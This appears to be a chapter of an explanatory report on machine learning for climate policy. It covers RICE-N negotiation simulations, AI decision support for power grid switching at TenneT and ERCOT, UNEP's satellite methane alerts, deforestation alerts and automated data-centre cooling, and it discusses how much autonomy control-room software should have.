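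Every year, each country first makes offers to the other three, then accepts or rejects the offers it has received, and finally acts. It can put no effort, half effort or full effort into each of three things: cleaner energy, methane cuts and land use. It can also spend 0%, 3% or 8% of output on protection against climate damage. Only the methane cuts are open to negotiation. The reward is proportional to

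−(*D* + *C*ₚ + *C*ₐ).

Here *D* is climate damage, which shrinks as protection builds up, and *C*ₚ is the cost of climate policy. *C*ₐ is the penalty a country incurs in any year in which its methane effort falls below the highest level it has accepted. The penalty is the same regardless of the size of the shortfall.

The table gives the results for the middle of three damage settings. The ranges cover three training runs, and the combined reward leaves out the penalties themselves. Rewards are negative because they measure costs, so a figure closer to zero is better.

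| Arrangement | Peak warming (°C) | Combined reward | Highest average promise accepted (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort, fixed in advance | 1.512 | −87.12 | none made |
| Promises without penalty | 1.539 to 1.560 | −89.50 to −88.15 | not reported |
| Low penalty | 1.470 to 1.483 | −85.86 to −85.10 | 0.68 |
| Medium penalty | 1.467 to 1.473 | −85.57 to −85.25 | 0.83 |
| High penalty | 1.467 to 1.476 | −88.53 to −85.71 | 0.32 |

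Without a penalty, the countries did worse than if they had all followed the same simple plan. Their efforts were also uneven, with individual countries' shares of the total ranging from 13% to 46%. To find out why, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues reduced one country's effort in the equal-effort plan. That country's reward rose by 0.09, while each of the other three lost 0.09. This is a smaller version of the free-rider problem in the four-country example.

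A low penalty was enough to bring peak warming below the equal-effort figure. The learning programs could beat that figure because equal effort is a fixed plan and not the best possible one. With the low penalty, countries still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. With a medium penalty, they broke none and accepted more ambitious commitments.

With a high penalty, the countries avoided ambitious commitments. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues attribute this to learned incentives, which might arise through trial and error. A program that is still learning tries different actions, so it sometimes breaks a promise by accident. Suppose a country gains 2 in return for a promise but falls short 10% of the time. A penalty of 5 then takes away 0.5 on average, so the promise is still worth making. A penalty of 50 takes away 5 on average, so the country learns to refuse, or to accept only promises that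 it is unlikely to break, such as a promise of zero effort.

A government might reason similarly. It can't be sure of winning the next election or avoiding a recession, so the harsher the punishment for missing a target, the more cautious the target it will sign. Economists have found a related trade-off without using learning programs. *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) compares a small club with large emission cuts to a wider one that has to accept a lower carbon tax.

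Peak warming was about the same with the high penalty as with the medium one, although the countries promised much less under the high penalty. The combined reward was also lower in the worst run, probably because the countries spent more than they needed to on emission cuts or protection, or spent it less well. So the experiment supports the claim that harsh penalties discourage promises, but it doesn't show that they lead to more warming.

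All these differences are also small. The gap between no penalty and a medium one is less than 0.1 °C, and three runs are few for a method whose results vary with the random start.

### Would any of these agreements hold?

Showing that countries would keep an agreement requires showing that none of them would gain by leaving it. Rawat describes a direct test that the builders of one simulated economy used. They froze the behaviour of all agents but one, trained that one to exploit the situation, and measured how much it gained. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues ran a simpler check, but on the fixed equal-effort plan and not on the agreements that their simulated countries had learned to make. Wozny and colleagues list the lack of such testing as a shortcoming of their entry. They want to see whether a club survives when its largest members leave, but they thought RICE-N's sanctions needed repair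 before anyone could test this properly.

It is also unclear what the learning programs have found when training ends. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 3)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) doubted that the competition's learning method reliably reached an equilibrium, let alone a good one. All the countries learn at once, so each is adjusting to behaviour that is about to change. For example, if one country starts making a generous offer, it benefits only after another country has learned to accept, and by then the first may have stopped offering. Rawat notes that Zhang and colleagues don't commit to any particular kind of equilibrium in the 2025 version.

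These simulations differ most from real diplomacy in how agreements are enforced. The 2022 paper on RICE-N stresses that no central authority can make countries keep a climate agreement, yet the action masks do what such an authority would do. The fines in the 2026 study also need someone to collect them. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues point out that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of central sanctions.

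Tariffs are more realistic because countries can impose them on their own. The European Union has designed a charge on carbon-intensive imports based on the difference between its own carbon price and the exporter's. But tariffs that vary by country must comply with world trade law, which normally requires equal treatment. Wozny and colleagues argue that an exception for conserving natural resources would cover a climate club, but a trade court might disagree.

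The designers also choose the countries' goals. In RICE-N a region cares about consumption, so it will never reject a profitable deal because voters find it humiliating, or demand compensation for past emissions. In the 2026 study's runs without penalties, changing the damage setting from low to high lowered peak warming from about 1.57 °C to between 1.49 and 1.53 °C. Making the countries identical helped the researchers isolate strategic behaviour, but it removed differences in income, vulnerability and bargaining power, which they say "dominate real negotiations". They describe their work as a proof of concept that supports qualitative statements about mechanisms but not quantitative predictions about countries. Wozny and colleagues likewise warn policymakers against taking the outputs literally. The *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* summary for lay readers makes a stronger claim, calling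 RICE-N "a more realistic way to explore" negotiation strategies. RICE-N is more realistic than assuming that every country complies, but that assumption is very unrealistic.

Countries have to accept the protocol before any of this begins. Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023), in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, see this as a main difficulty of the approach, because at least a majority of the players must agree on the permitted actions and rules. In a simulation, the programmer imposes them. A government that expects to lose from a climate club would contest the rules first, but the model does not include that dispute.

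### Proposed repairs

Heitzig and colleagues suggest several changes to RICE-N. A mediator could propose deals, check what countries report and estimate whether each can deliver. The current model assumes that every region reports its data truthfully and that any region that signs an agreement manages to carry it out at home. They would also add lobby groups and factions in parliament that can block a policy, and let countries negotiate in ordinary language. For training, they recommend letting countries adjust their cuts smoothly instead of choosing from a fixed list, and using learning programs that predict how the others are about to change. They say that only systematic testing can show whether these changes help.

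*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (2023), by the same team, presents their most interesting idea, an enforcement protocol in which each country states what it will do if the others do enough. Suppose A and B each promise to cut emissions by 20% if the other countries cut theirs by 15% on average, and C promises to cut 10% if the others cut 20% on average. The promises take effect because all three conditions hold when A and B cut 20% and C cuts 10%. If B withdraws, A's and C's conditions fail and all the cuts lapse, so B can't leave and still benefit from the others' cuts.

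Each country could write its conditional promise into national law, which would avoid the need for a world authority. But domestic courts would have to hold governments to these laws, and a later parliament could repeal them. A fourth country could also benefit from the other three countries' cuts without passing such a law, unless the three make their cuts depend on what the fourth does as well.

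### Have negotiators used these tools?

The organisers of the RICE-N competition wanted to reach policymakers. Salesforce, the software company whose research arm helped create the simulation, announced plans for a working group and a peer-reviewed paper. Salesforce's lead scientist, Stephan Zheng, said in RTInsights' *Climate Change Negotiations Could Be Empowered by AI* that a policy brief would follow if the findings were suitable. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025. This literature gives no sign that a delegation has used RICE-N, or the newer simulation with penalties, to prepare a position or draft a text.

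Given the problems with enforcement and testing, it would be worrying to rely on these simulations to predict what other countries will do. But it already seems defensible for a team drafting an agreement to run its rules through a simulation to look for loopholes, such as a penalty that countries can escape by promising nothing. The team could then ask people who know the governments involved whether those governments would exploit them.

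## Who decides when machine learning helps to run a power grid?

Much of the work of cutting emissions falls to the people who run power grids. Wind and solar farms produce power when the weather allows, not when customers want it. Many are also in the countryside, where engineers built the grid to bring in modest amounts of power, not to carry large amounts out. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a part of the Dutch grid where cheap land has sharply increased requests to connect solar parks. Operators there have to intervene more often or run the lines closer to their limits.

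A grid is congested when more power is due to flow through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. An overloaded line can fail and shift its power onto nearby lines, which may then fail too, eventually causing a regional blackout. Congestion also delays the energy transition. In a growing number of Dutch regions, customers can't get new or larger connections, and TenneT, which runs the country's high-voltage grid, regularly postpones maintenance because it can't take the equipment out of service.

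Operators often deal with congestion through redispatch, paying power stations on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and others on the far side to produce more. Elia Group (2023), which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, put the cost of managing congestion in Germany at about €215 million in 2013, €2.3 billion in 2021 and €4.2 billion in 2022. Operators can also change the layout of the network so that power takes different routes. This costs little because the equipment is already there, but finding a good layout is hard.

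### Why operators can't simply choose a route

Suppose a wind farm sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a city over two routes, each of which can carry 50 MW. Operators can't just assign 45 MW to each. In the approximation that engineers use for quick calculations, the flow on a route is

*flow* = (θ₁ − θ₂) / *x*.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends, and their difference measures how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. The reactance, *x*, measures how strongly the route opposes alternating current. Both routes have the same ends, so if the southern route has twice the reactance of the northern one, it carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW. The northern route is then at 120% of its limit, while the southern route is still below its own.

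Redispatch would cut the wind farm's output by 15 MW and start up 15 MW of generation in the city. A switching action that doubled the northern route's reactance would instead put 45 MW on each route and waste no wind.

Grid operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer. The new layout fails this test because if either route breaks, the other has to carry all 90 MW, or 180% of its limit. To pass with only two routes, the operator would have to turn the wind farm down to 50 MW. Real grids usually have more routes, so a new layout can sometimes spread the power well enough to pass.

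Most of this switching happens in substations, where lines, generators and customers connect to thick metal conductors called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation into two electrically separate points. A substation with ten of these connected elements can assign them to two busbars in 2¹⁰ ways, but swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing, so it has 2⁹ = 512 different layouts. Ten such substations have 512¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, combinations. Even if the operator allows no more than three of the ten to be split at once, about 16 billion combinations remain, and the best one may change between noon and night.

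Nobody can search every combination of switching actions by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) reported that operators mostly explored solutions manually and tested them in a simulator. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project of the British system operator NESO, manual methods get more complex once an operator combines two or three switching actions.

### Proposing a layout and checking it

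A reinforcement learning agent can learn which switching actions are promising by practising on a simulated grid. It receives the load on each line, the expected supply and demand, and the current layout, then picks an action. Its reward might be high when every line stays below its limit and lower for each megawatt of redispatch. After many simulated days, the agent can quickly suggest a few promising actions without trying all the others.

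A power-flow calculation can then check each layout the agent suggests. It simulates losing each line and transformer in turn, recalculates the flows and rejects any layout that leaves something overloaded. The check doesn't depend on how the agent chose the layout, so it works even if nobody understands the neural network.

This is an advantage over a displacement forecast, for example, which no equation can confirm. But the check covers only what the calculation models. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that a layout can pass the quick calculation and still have problems with voltage, with stability after a disturbance, or with the equipment that protects the grid from faults. Their calculation also treats the forecast of supply and demand as certain.

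A check also cannot supply a good plan that the search never proposed. Groeneveld and colleagues tested for this with data from the Dutch grid, comparing full-day plans on four measures that TenneT uses. The following example is invented.

| Plan | Worst N-1 loading | Most couplers open at once | Layout changes in the day | Hours away from the normal layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal layout | 118% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
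| Split one substation all day | 97% | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Split one substation at midday | 99% | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Split two substations at midday | 88% | 2 | 2 | 8 |

None of these plans beats another on every measure. The normal layout is simplest but unsafe, and the plan with the lowest loading needs more switching, which wears out equipment and gives people more chances to make a mistake. A plan with 101% loading, two open couplers, three changes and ten hours away from normal would be excluded, because the last plan in the table is at least as good on all four measures.

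Groeneveld and colleagues found a way to calculate every best trade-off within set limits on open couplers and layout changes. Their algorithm divides the day into blocks with one layout each. With at most three changes in 24 hours, for example, there are only 2,048 ways to divide the day. For each block, the algorithm looks for the layout whose worst hour is least bad. On a highly congested day this took less than three minutes, not counting the earlier, separate calculation of the flows for each layout.

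They then ran an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many plans and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It missed plans that needed few switches and had no overloads in the quick calculation. An operator who saw only its results might have paid for redispatch unnecessarily. The experiment did not include a reinforcement learning agent, but such agents don't guarantee a complete list either. As with DICE, machine learning may add little on problems small enough for a conventional method to solve.

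### GridOptions in the Dutch control room

TenneT has put a decision-support tool called GridOptions into its control room. Its developers call it AI-based, but its first version uses conventional optimisation, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

The GridOptions program covers nine substations. Each evening, operators check whether the grid is likely to be safe the next day, and they can wait about an hour for advice.

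1. It runs the quick flow calculation for every relevant layout and every hour, with and without the loss of an element.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within limits for many hours in a row.
3. It gives random weights to goals such as low loading and few switches, and finds the cheapest sequence of layouts for each set of weights.
4. It groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they use.
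5. It tests these with a more exact calculation, in the same software that operators already use, and shows the results on a dashboard.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They also report a significant improvement over the plans operators usually consider, but give no figures for that comparison.

TenneT first deployed a limited version of the design, which tested a fixed list of plans against each day's forecast. The full design's calculations took too long, and a new set of plans every day would have overwhelmed the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. Developers would update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. This reduces performance somewhat, but it gives operators time to study a plan before they have to decide on it.

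GridOptions can't switch anything, so the operator chooses a plan and directs the switching by telephone. But the software has some control in practice, because it determines which plans the operator sees. A plan that it discards in step 2 is unlikely to come up in the control room. The monthly review is a good opportunity to look for such missing plans, and an exact method like the one Groeneveld and colleagues developed could help to find them.

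Operators seem to like the tool. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all eight of its users, senior operators who each worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the last tasks, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. The operators averaged 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in AI and willingness to use it.

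The tool also scored 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload, but those figures come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did well on the tasks. More importantly, the test did not include a case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, so although it shows that operators can use the tool, it doesn't show whether they would notice when they shouldn't rely on it. The developers hope that showing several options, with evidence for and against each, will keep people from relying on the tool too much or too little. That is plausible, but this test could not confirm it.

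### From advice to teamwork

GridOptions suggests plans, but operators can't ask it to revise them. An operator who likes most of a plan but knows that a crew will be working at one substation can't tell the program to keep that substation as it is and rearrange the rest. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos set out to design a tool that would allow such requests in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026). They held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators described their reasoning aloud.

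The sessions showed that decisions depend on how much time is left and how reliable the forecast is. A day ahead, operators have time to think, but the weather is still uncertain. In real time, they know what the problem is but have little time to fix it. Koster and colleagues propose a different division of work for each stage.

| Stage | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
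| Day ahead | Compares weather scenarios and avoids committing too early | Finds plans for each scenario and tests them against the others |
| During the day | Weighs cost against risk and fixes the parts of a plan worth keeping | Searches again around those parts and warns when a plan stops working |
| Real time | Limits the search to one region and picks a plan | Searches for a remedy within minutes |

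In all three cases the operator still approves the plan, but she also directs the search. This addresses missed plans better than another confirmation button would, because an operator who suspects there is a better option can have the software look for it. Koster and colleagues offer a design and a sketch of the screens, but they haven't measured whether this approach works. More rounds of searching could add to the operator's workload.

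AI4REALNET is a €4 million European project to develop learning agents for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include TenneT and the French grid operator RTE. The project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* (CORDIS), describes three levels of automation: full human control, "co-learning" between people and AI, and "trustworthy full AI-based control". So the operator might approve each action, share the work with the software, or leave the actions to it.

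The agents train in Grid2Op, a simulated power grid. CORDIS reports that an agent trained by imitation outperformed agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The project has also built programs meant to predict when an agent is about to fail. *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software by its coordinator, Bessa, lists this among the alarm functions. Such an alarm could be more useful to an operator than a long explanation of each suggestion, because it would signal when to take over. But the alarm is also a prediction, and it could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the agent.

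The project has defined 12 scenarios and 62 measures of performance to test its work. Some of its programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. It also has procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, although neither CORDIS nor Bessa gives results from trials with operators. Bessa planned to combine the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026. He presents the software partly as a way to test AI with people in the loop in line with the EU AI Act. Until operators have used the software under pressure, the project is better evidence of agents' abilities in a simulator than of how much a control room should let them do.

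### Forecasts and market data in Texas

Machine learning has a smaller role at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers who can change their consumption. Both forecasts cover up to a week ahead and update every hour, with values at five-minute intervals for the first two hours. The main forecast averages several machine learning models, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

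Neither tool recommends an action, so both are decision support in the narrowest sense. Staff use the forecasts to analyse problems and make any decisions themselves. A forecast can still shape those decisions. If it shows batteries three-quarters full on a winter evening when they are nearly empty, an operator may not arrange enough backup power, and no approval step would reveal the mistake. A model also has fewer past examples of extreme weather to learn from than of ordinary weather.

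ERCOT is developing another tool to find errors in market prices. A conventional program uses data from many sources to calculate what power stations should produce and at what price, and most price anomalies come from incorrect input data. The current rule-based search for these errors is slow, and some could stay hidden for more than six months. According to ERCOT, early results suggest that the new tool finds causes faster. This use is promising because the machine learning model checks an automatic process rather than adding another, and staff can look into each alert.

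ERCOT lists more ambitious possibilities, including large language models that might one day suggest emergency actions to operators, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. But it says these models lack safety guardrails and aren't adapted to physical principles, which limits their reliability in critical work. This is a reason to check any such suggestion with a power-flow calculation before an operator sees it.

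ERCOT also faces more mundane obstacles to using machine learning. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff have experience building machine learning models. It must follow the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids. Some of NERC's definitions may have to change before ERCOT can use cloud computing for protected systems. ERCOT also attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do. PJM (2024), another large US grid operator, likewise concluded from its own experience that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

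### How much should the software do alone?

Speed is the best argument for more autonomy. Bessa writes that traditional control-room tools can be too slow to find a new layout in real time, and a person adds further delay. Lindner (2026), a doctoral thesis on German grids, examines "curative" operation, in which operators prepare a remedy and use it only if something fails. This avoids paying for redispatch every time a failure might cause an overload, but once a line has failed, there may be no time for anyone to study a proposal.

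This argument doesn't apply to GridOptions, because the operators using it have an evening to decide and removing their approval would save little time. Even in curative operation, people can approve a remedy in advance and let software trigger it when a specified line fails, much as the Maeslant Barrier closes at a preset water level. Operators would be over the loop for that action, but they would know exactly what the software would do. Letting a learning agent invent a remedy on the spot would be much harder to justify, because nobody could have examined it beforehand.

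Complexity is a weaker reason for autonomy than it first appears, because an operator who can't search 10²⁷ combinations can still judge one plan. The software can find the plan, and a separate calculation can check its flows. The operator can then weigh extra switching against a wider safety margin and consider things missing from the data, such as a crew on site or a forecast that looks wrong. Her approval adds little if she has no time to do this or no information beyond what is on the screen.

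Control rooms also have limited staff and attention. In 2024, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a report on whether machine learning can help operators with data overload and growing mental load. The problem is more acute in local distribution grids, which have many more substations to watch. *GridAssist*, a project at the German university FAU, is developing automated congestion management for such grids and testing it in real-time simulations based on field data. A mistake in a local grid usually affects fewer people than one in the high-voltage grid, so local grids seem a more sensible place to try automatic switching. But automation also needs people who can maintain and question the models, and ERCOT's experience suggests they are scarce too.

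The main argument for keeping approval with operators concerns rare events. A tool can give good advice for years and then face a combination of weather and failures that its designers never tested. Someone has to recognise this and run the grid without the tool. An operator who has picked a layout from a list every evening for five years will have had little practice in working one out herself, which is the skill she would need when the tool fails. Experiments are needed to show whether operators in her position notice bad advice, and the user test at TenneT did not examine this.

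Bessa's presentation states that "humans remain accountable", which is hard to reconcile with full AI-based control unless it is clear which humans are accountable. If an agent switches a substation within seconds and causes a blackout, the operator on duty had no real chance to prevent it. The managers who allowed the agent to act, set its limits and accepted its test results should then be held responsible, and they should have to sign those decisions before the agent is switched on.

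## Have these systems cut emissions?

A better layout for a power grid cuts emissions only if an operator uses it and wind power then replaces power from coal or gas. Any claim that machine learning has cut emissions therefore combines three claims: the system predicts well, someone acts on its output, and emissions are lower than they would otherwise have been. Researchers can test predictions on old data, but establishing what would have happened without the system is much harder.

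This section starts with methane because the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes figures for most stages of its Methane Alert and Response System. Over 20 years, methane is around 80 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, but it stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly. The largest 10% of oil and gas facilities release about 40% of the sector's methane.

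### From a satellite image to an alert

Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a plume leaves a faint dark patch in images taken at those wavelengths. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how UNEP searches for these patches.

1. Every morning, a program processes new images of more than 3,800 monitored sites from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which together cover the globe about every two days.
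2. It pairs each image with the most similar cloud-free image of the same place from the past three months, and adds wind data. A dark roof looks the same in both images, whereas a plume changes.
3. A neural network estimates the probability that each pixel shows methane, and the program turns these estimates into a score for the whole image.
4. Analysts review the images with high scores, alongside earlier images of the site.
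5. If a plume is recent and the analysts can trace it to a facility, UNEP notifies the government and the operator.

The network learned from images that people had labelled by hand, often spending up to five minutes on each. In a test on 43,529 images from 2024 with 1,813 known plumes, it found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. Because plumes are rare, false flags would outnumber correct ones at those rates, by about 3,300 to 1,430. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags to roughly 420, but the network would then find only about 1,050 plumes.

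Those tests can include only plumes that people recognised in the images. A better check uses experiments in which Stanford researchers released known amounts of methane as satellites passed over. The network detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only five of the 13 releases between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour.

UNEP also uses models on images from three instruments that reveal smaller leaks by splitting light into many narrow bands. These models search entire images, not just known sites. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) covers their first 11 months of use.

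| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Flags that analysts had not yet reviewed | 112,778 |
| Flags that analysts rejected | 28,738 |
| Flags that analysts confirmed as plumes | 2,851 |
| Confirmed plumes that led to a notification | 834 |
| Repairs that machine learning made possible | At least 1 |

Analysts rejected about ten flags for every one they confirmed, so they do more than approve the models' output. They also found 1,076 plumes that the models had missed. After confirming the real plumes in an image, an analyst can delete all the other flags with one click. This makes rejection the default, which protects companies from false accusations but could discard a real leak that the analyst overlooked.

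The backlog is more worrying. Even if only one in 100 of the unreviewed flags is real, nobody has yet looked at more than 1,000 real plumes. Růžička and colleagues want better ways to rank the flags, which seems more useful at this point than producing more of them.

Machine learning has still greatly reduced the work of finding methane plumes. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that finding 500 plumes without their model would mean reviewing 22 times as many images, and that a team of five can now do the work of dozens. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press notice, AI flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before an expert reviewed them.

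The analysts also have to find out whom to notify. No complete, up-to-date database lists who owns the world's oil and gas facilities, and ownership often changes. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say this is why they can't fully automate notification, so a more accurate neural network would not remove the need for people.

### From an alert to a repair

Each notification includes a picture of the plume, its location, the probable operator, the estimated emission rate and the number of earlier detections. It goes to a contact the government has chosen. A UNEP case manager follows up after a few days to ask what has been done.

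UNEP (2026) reported in June that it had issued more than 5,000 methane alerts in 33 countries and that only 13% had received a response. The response rate had earlier risen from 1% to 12% in a year, according to The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*. A response means that someone investigated and sent information back, but not necessarily that anyone repaired the leak.

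The rate is the number of sources with a response divided by the number with an alert, over 12 months, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). A site that triggers ten alerts therefore counts as answered even if its operator responds only once.

By 12 November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to the press release *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (Business News This Week, 2026). Thirteen countries had reached a response rate of at least 80%, and nine of those had reached 100%. UNEP wants to help other countries reach 80% by 2030.

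UNEP warns that some countries face technical barriers to responding, so a lack of response doesn't necessarily mean indifference. Even a willing official may lack the power to make an oil company act. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance that the International Energy Agency wrote with UNEP's methane observatory, recommends giving officials clear legal authority to demand answers and repairs. It proposes non-binding deadlines of 30 days for governments to complete the process in the most urgent cases and 90 days in the least urgent.

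Buyers of oil and gas could add pressure to cut methane, but the European Union has moved to postpone rules that would create this pressure. Under a provisional deal described in The Brussels Times' *COP31 collapse*, importers would have to monitor and report methane from 2029 instead of 2027, and reporting of methane released per unit of fuel would start in 2030 instead of 2028.

### How much methane did the repairs save?

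The clearest case of a cut in emissions is at a gas disposal facility in Hassi Messaoud, Algeria, which had been leaking methane since at least 1999. UNEP sent repeated notifications from June 2024 and trained Algerian officials, and the emissions stopped on 14 October. Officials and operators confirmed that the notifications had prompted the repair. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the repair prevents 27,500 tonnes of methane emissions a year.

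One leak had lasted 25 years and stopped within months of the alerts, which is good evidence that the alerts mattered. It is weaker evidence for the value of machine learning, because researchers had already identified emissions at the site in satellite images from 2021. A site in Libya better shows what the model adds. The model detected a previously unknown source there, which the operator traced to tanks of drilling fluid and eliminated by reusing the fluid.

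UNEP's headline total is much less convincing because it appears to count methane that had already escaped. Its November release, printed by Business News This Week, credits countries and companies with methane cuts equal to the yearly emissions of 26 million cars. In July, UNRIC used almost 24 million cars as the equivalent for sources "estimated to have emitted 1.2 million tonnes of methane". Schonhardt, in *UN uses AI to curb methane emissions*, also describes the 1.2 million tonnes as methane released before anyone addressed the leaks. The five cases added since June account for another 125,000 tonnes, or nearly 2.5 million cars, bringing the total to about 26 million.

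The amount saved depends on how long each leak would have continued without the repair. Repairing the Algerian leak saves 275,000 tonnes if it would have lasted another ten years, but only about 2,300 if the operator would have fixed it a month later anyway. The saving is also uncertain for the repair that Růžička and colleagues credit to machine learning. Wind had blown out a flare at a Libyan oil field, and the operator relit it after the alert, but someone might soon have noticed the unlit flare anyway.

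A comparison group would help show whether these systems cut emissions, but the closest evidence comes from ground monitors. *Access to Monitoring Data Reduces Methane Intensity*, a preprint, covers 46 well sites and production facilities in two US basins. Emissions fell over time while operators could see live data and leak alerts. In one basin, the researchers then withheld the data for about six weeks, and the implied methane emissions per unit of oil and gas rose by more than 60%. The result is encouraging, but the period was short and other conditions may have changed at the same time.

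Global emissions have not shown a similar improvement. The International Energy Agency finds no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling, New Energy World reports. The agency puts the energy sector's emissions at just under 150 million tonnes. The total attributed to the repaired sources, accumulated over years, is less than 1% of that. Satellites also miss many smaller leaks, which together make up a significant share of global emissions, according to Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors*.

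### Forest alerts and enforcement

Deforestation alert systems compare new satellite images with earlier ones and flag places where tree cover has disappeared. Someone then has to reach the site before the clearing spreads.

The best causal evidence comes from Brazil, whose satellite-based DETER system has sent alerts to environmental inspectors since 2004. Inspectors can impose fines, seize equipment and ban the use of illegally cleared land. They go where deforestation is worst, so simply comparing places with many and few inspections would be misleading. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used differences in cloud cover instead. Clouds hide clearings from the satellite, so a municipality with a cloudy year gets fewer alerts and less enforcement, regardless of how much its landowners want to clear. After accounting for the weather's other effects,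 they found that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation, and that loggers and farmers did not simply move to neighboring municipalities.

This study supports combining alerts with penalties, but it can't show that alerts would work without inspectors. It also isn't really a test of machine learning, since DETER relied heavily on people to interpret its images.

Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues (2021) studied a more automated system in *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*. Anyone can subscribe for free to its alerts for a particular area. In Africa, subscriptions lowered the probability of deforestation by 18% compared with its 2011–2016 average, but they had no such effect on other continents. The African effect was larger in protected areas and on land under concession, where rules on clearing already existed. This result is less secure than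 the one from Brazil because people who subscribe may already be more determined to protect a forest.

### Cooling, from advice to automatic control

Turning software's output into emissions cuts takes fewer steps for cooling than for methane or forests, because the software's user owns the equipment and pays the electricity bill. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to apply the recommendations, but found that this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, the system was setting the controls itself.

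Every five minutes, the 2018 system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the program picked the best one that met the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the choice again before applying it, and operators could take back control at any time. People set the limits in advance and moved from in the loop to on the loop, in the terms used for the Maeslant Barrier.

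Google reported savings from both versions, but it measured them itself, in its own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial with an equipment company at two other facilities, where a learning program reduced energy use by about 9% and 13%. The developers ran this trial too, so independent results from more buildings would be valuable. The trial is still more informative than a simulation because it tested the software on working equipment.

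Cutting electricity use also reduces emissions more in some places than in others, because the source of the power varies. Saving 1 million kilowatt-hours avoids about 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the power would have come from gas plants emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but almost none if it would have come from surplus wind.

### The emissions balance

*Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (Kaack, Donti and colleagues, 2022) divides AI's effect on emissions into the emissions from computing, the immediate effects of an application, and its wider effects on the economy. For cooling software, computing emissions come from training and running the neural networks, and the immediate effect is lower electricity use. If cheaper cooling leads companies to build more data centres, the wider effect could cancel part of the saving.

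Computing emissions are tiny for some climate applications. Růžička and colleagues timed their methane detector on a laptop, where the version UNEP uses would need about 8 seconds per image. At that rate, all 25,024 images from the first 11 months would take about 56 hours, excluding training and data preparation. Large language models and other AI services require far more computing, so it would be misleading to use a small methane detector to justify their electricity use.

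Machine learning can also raise emissions directly, for example by helping oil companies get more out of existing wells. If it increased the output of a field producing 100,000 barrels a day by 2%, the field would produce 730,000 extra barrels a year, and burning them would release roughly 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere, so the net increase would be smaller, but a count that includes only helpful applications would leave it out.

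Global estimates are much more speculative. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030. It estimated that the resulting emissions would grow from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million by 2035. Its optimistic estimate was that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, around 5% of all emissions from energy.

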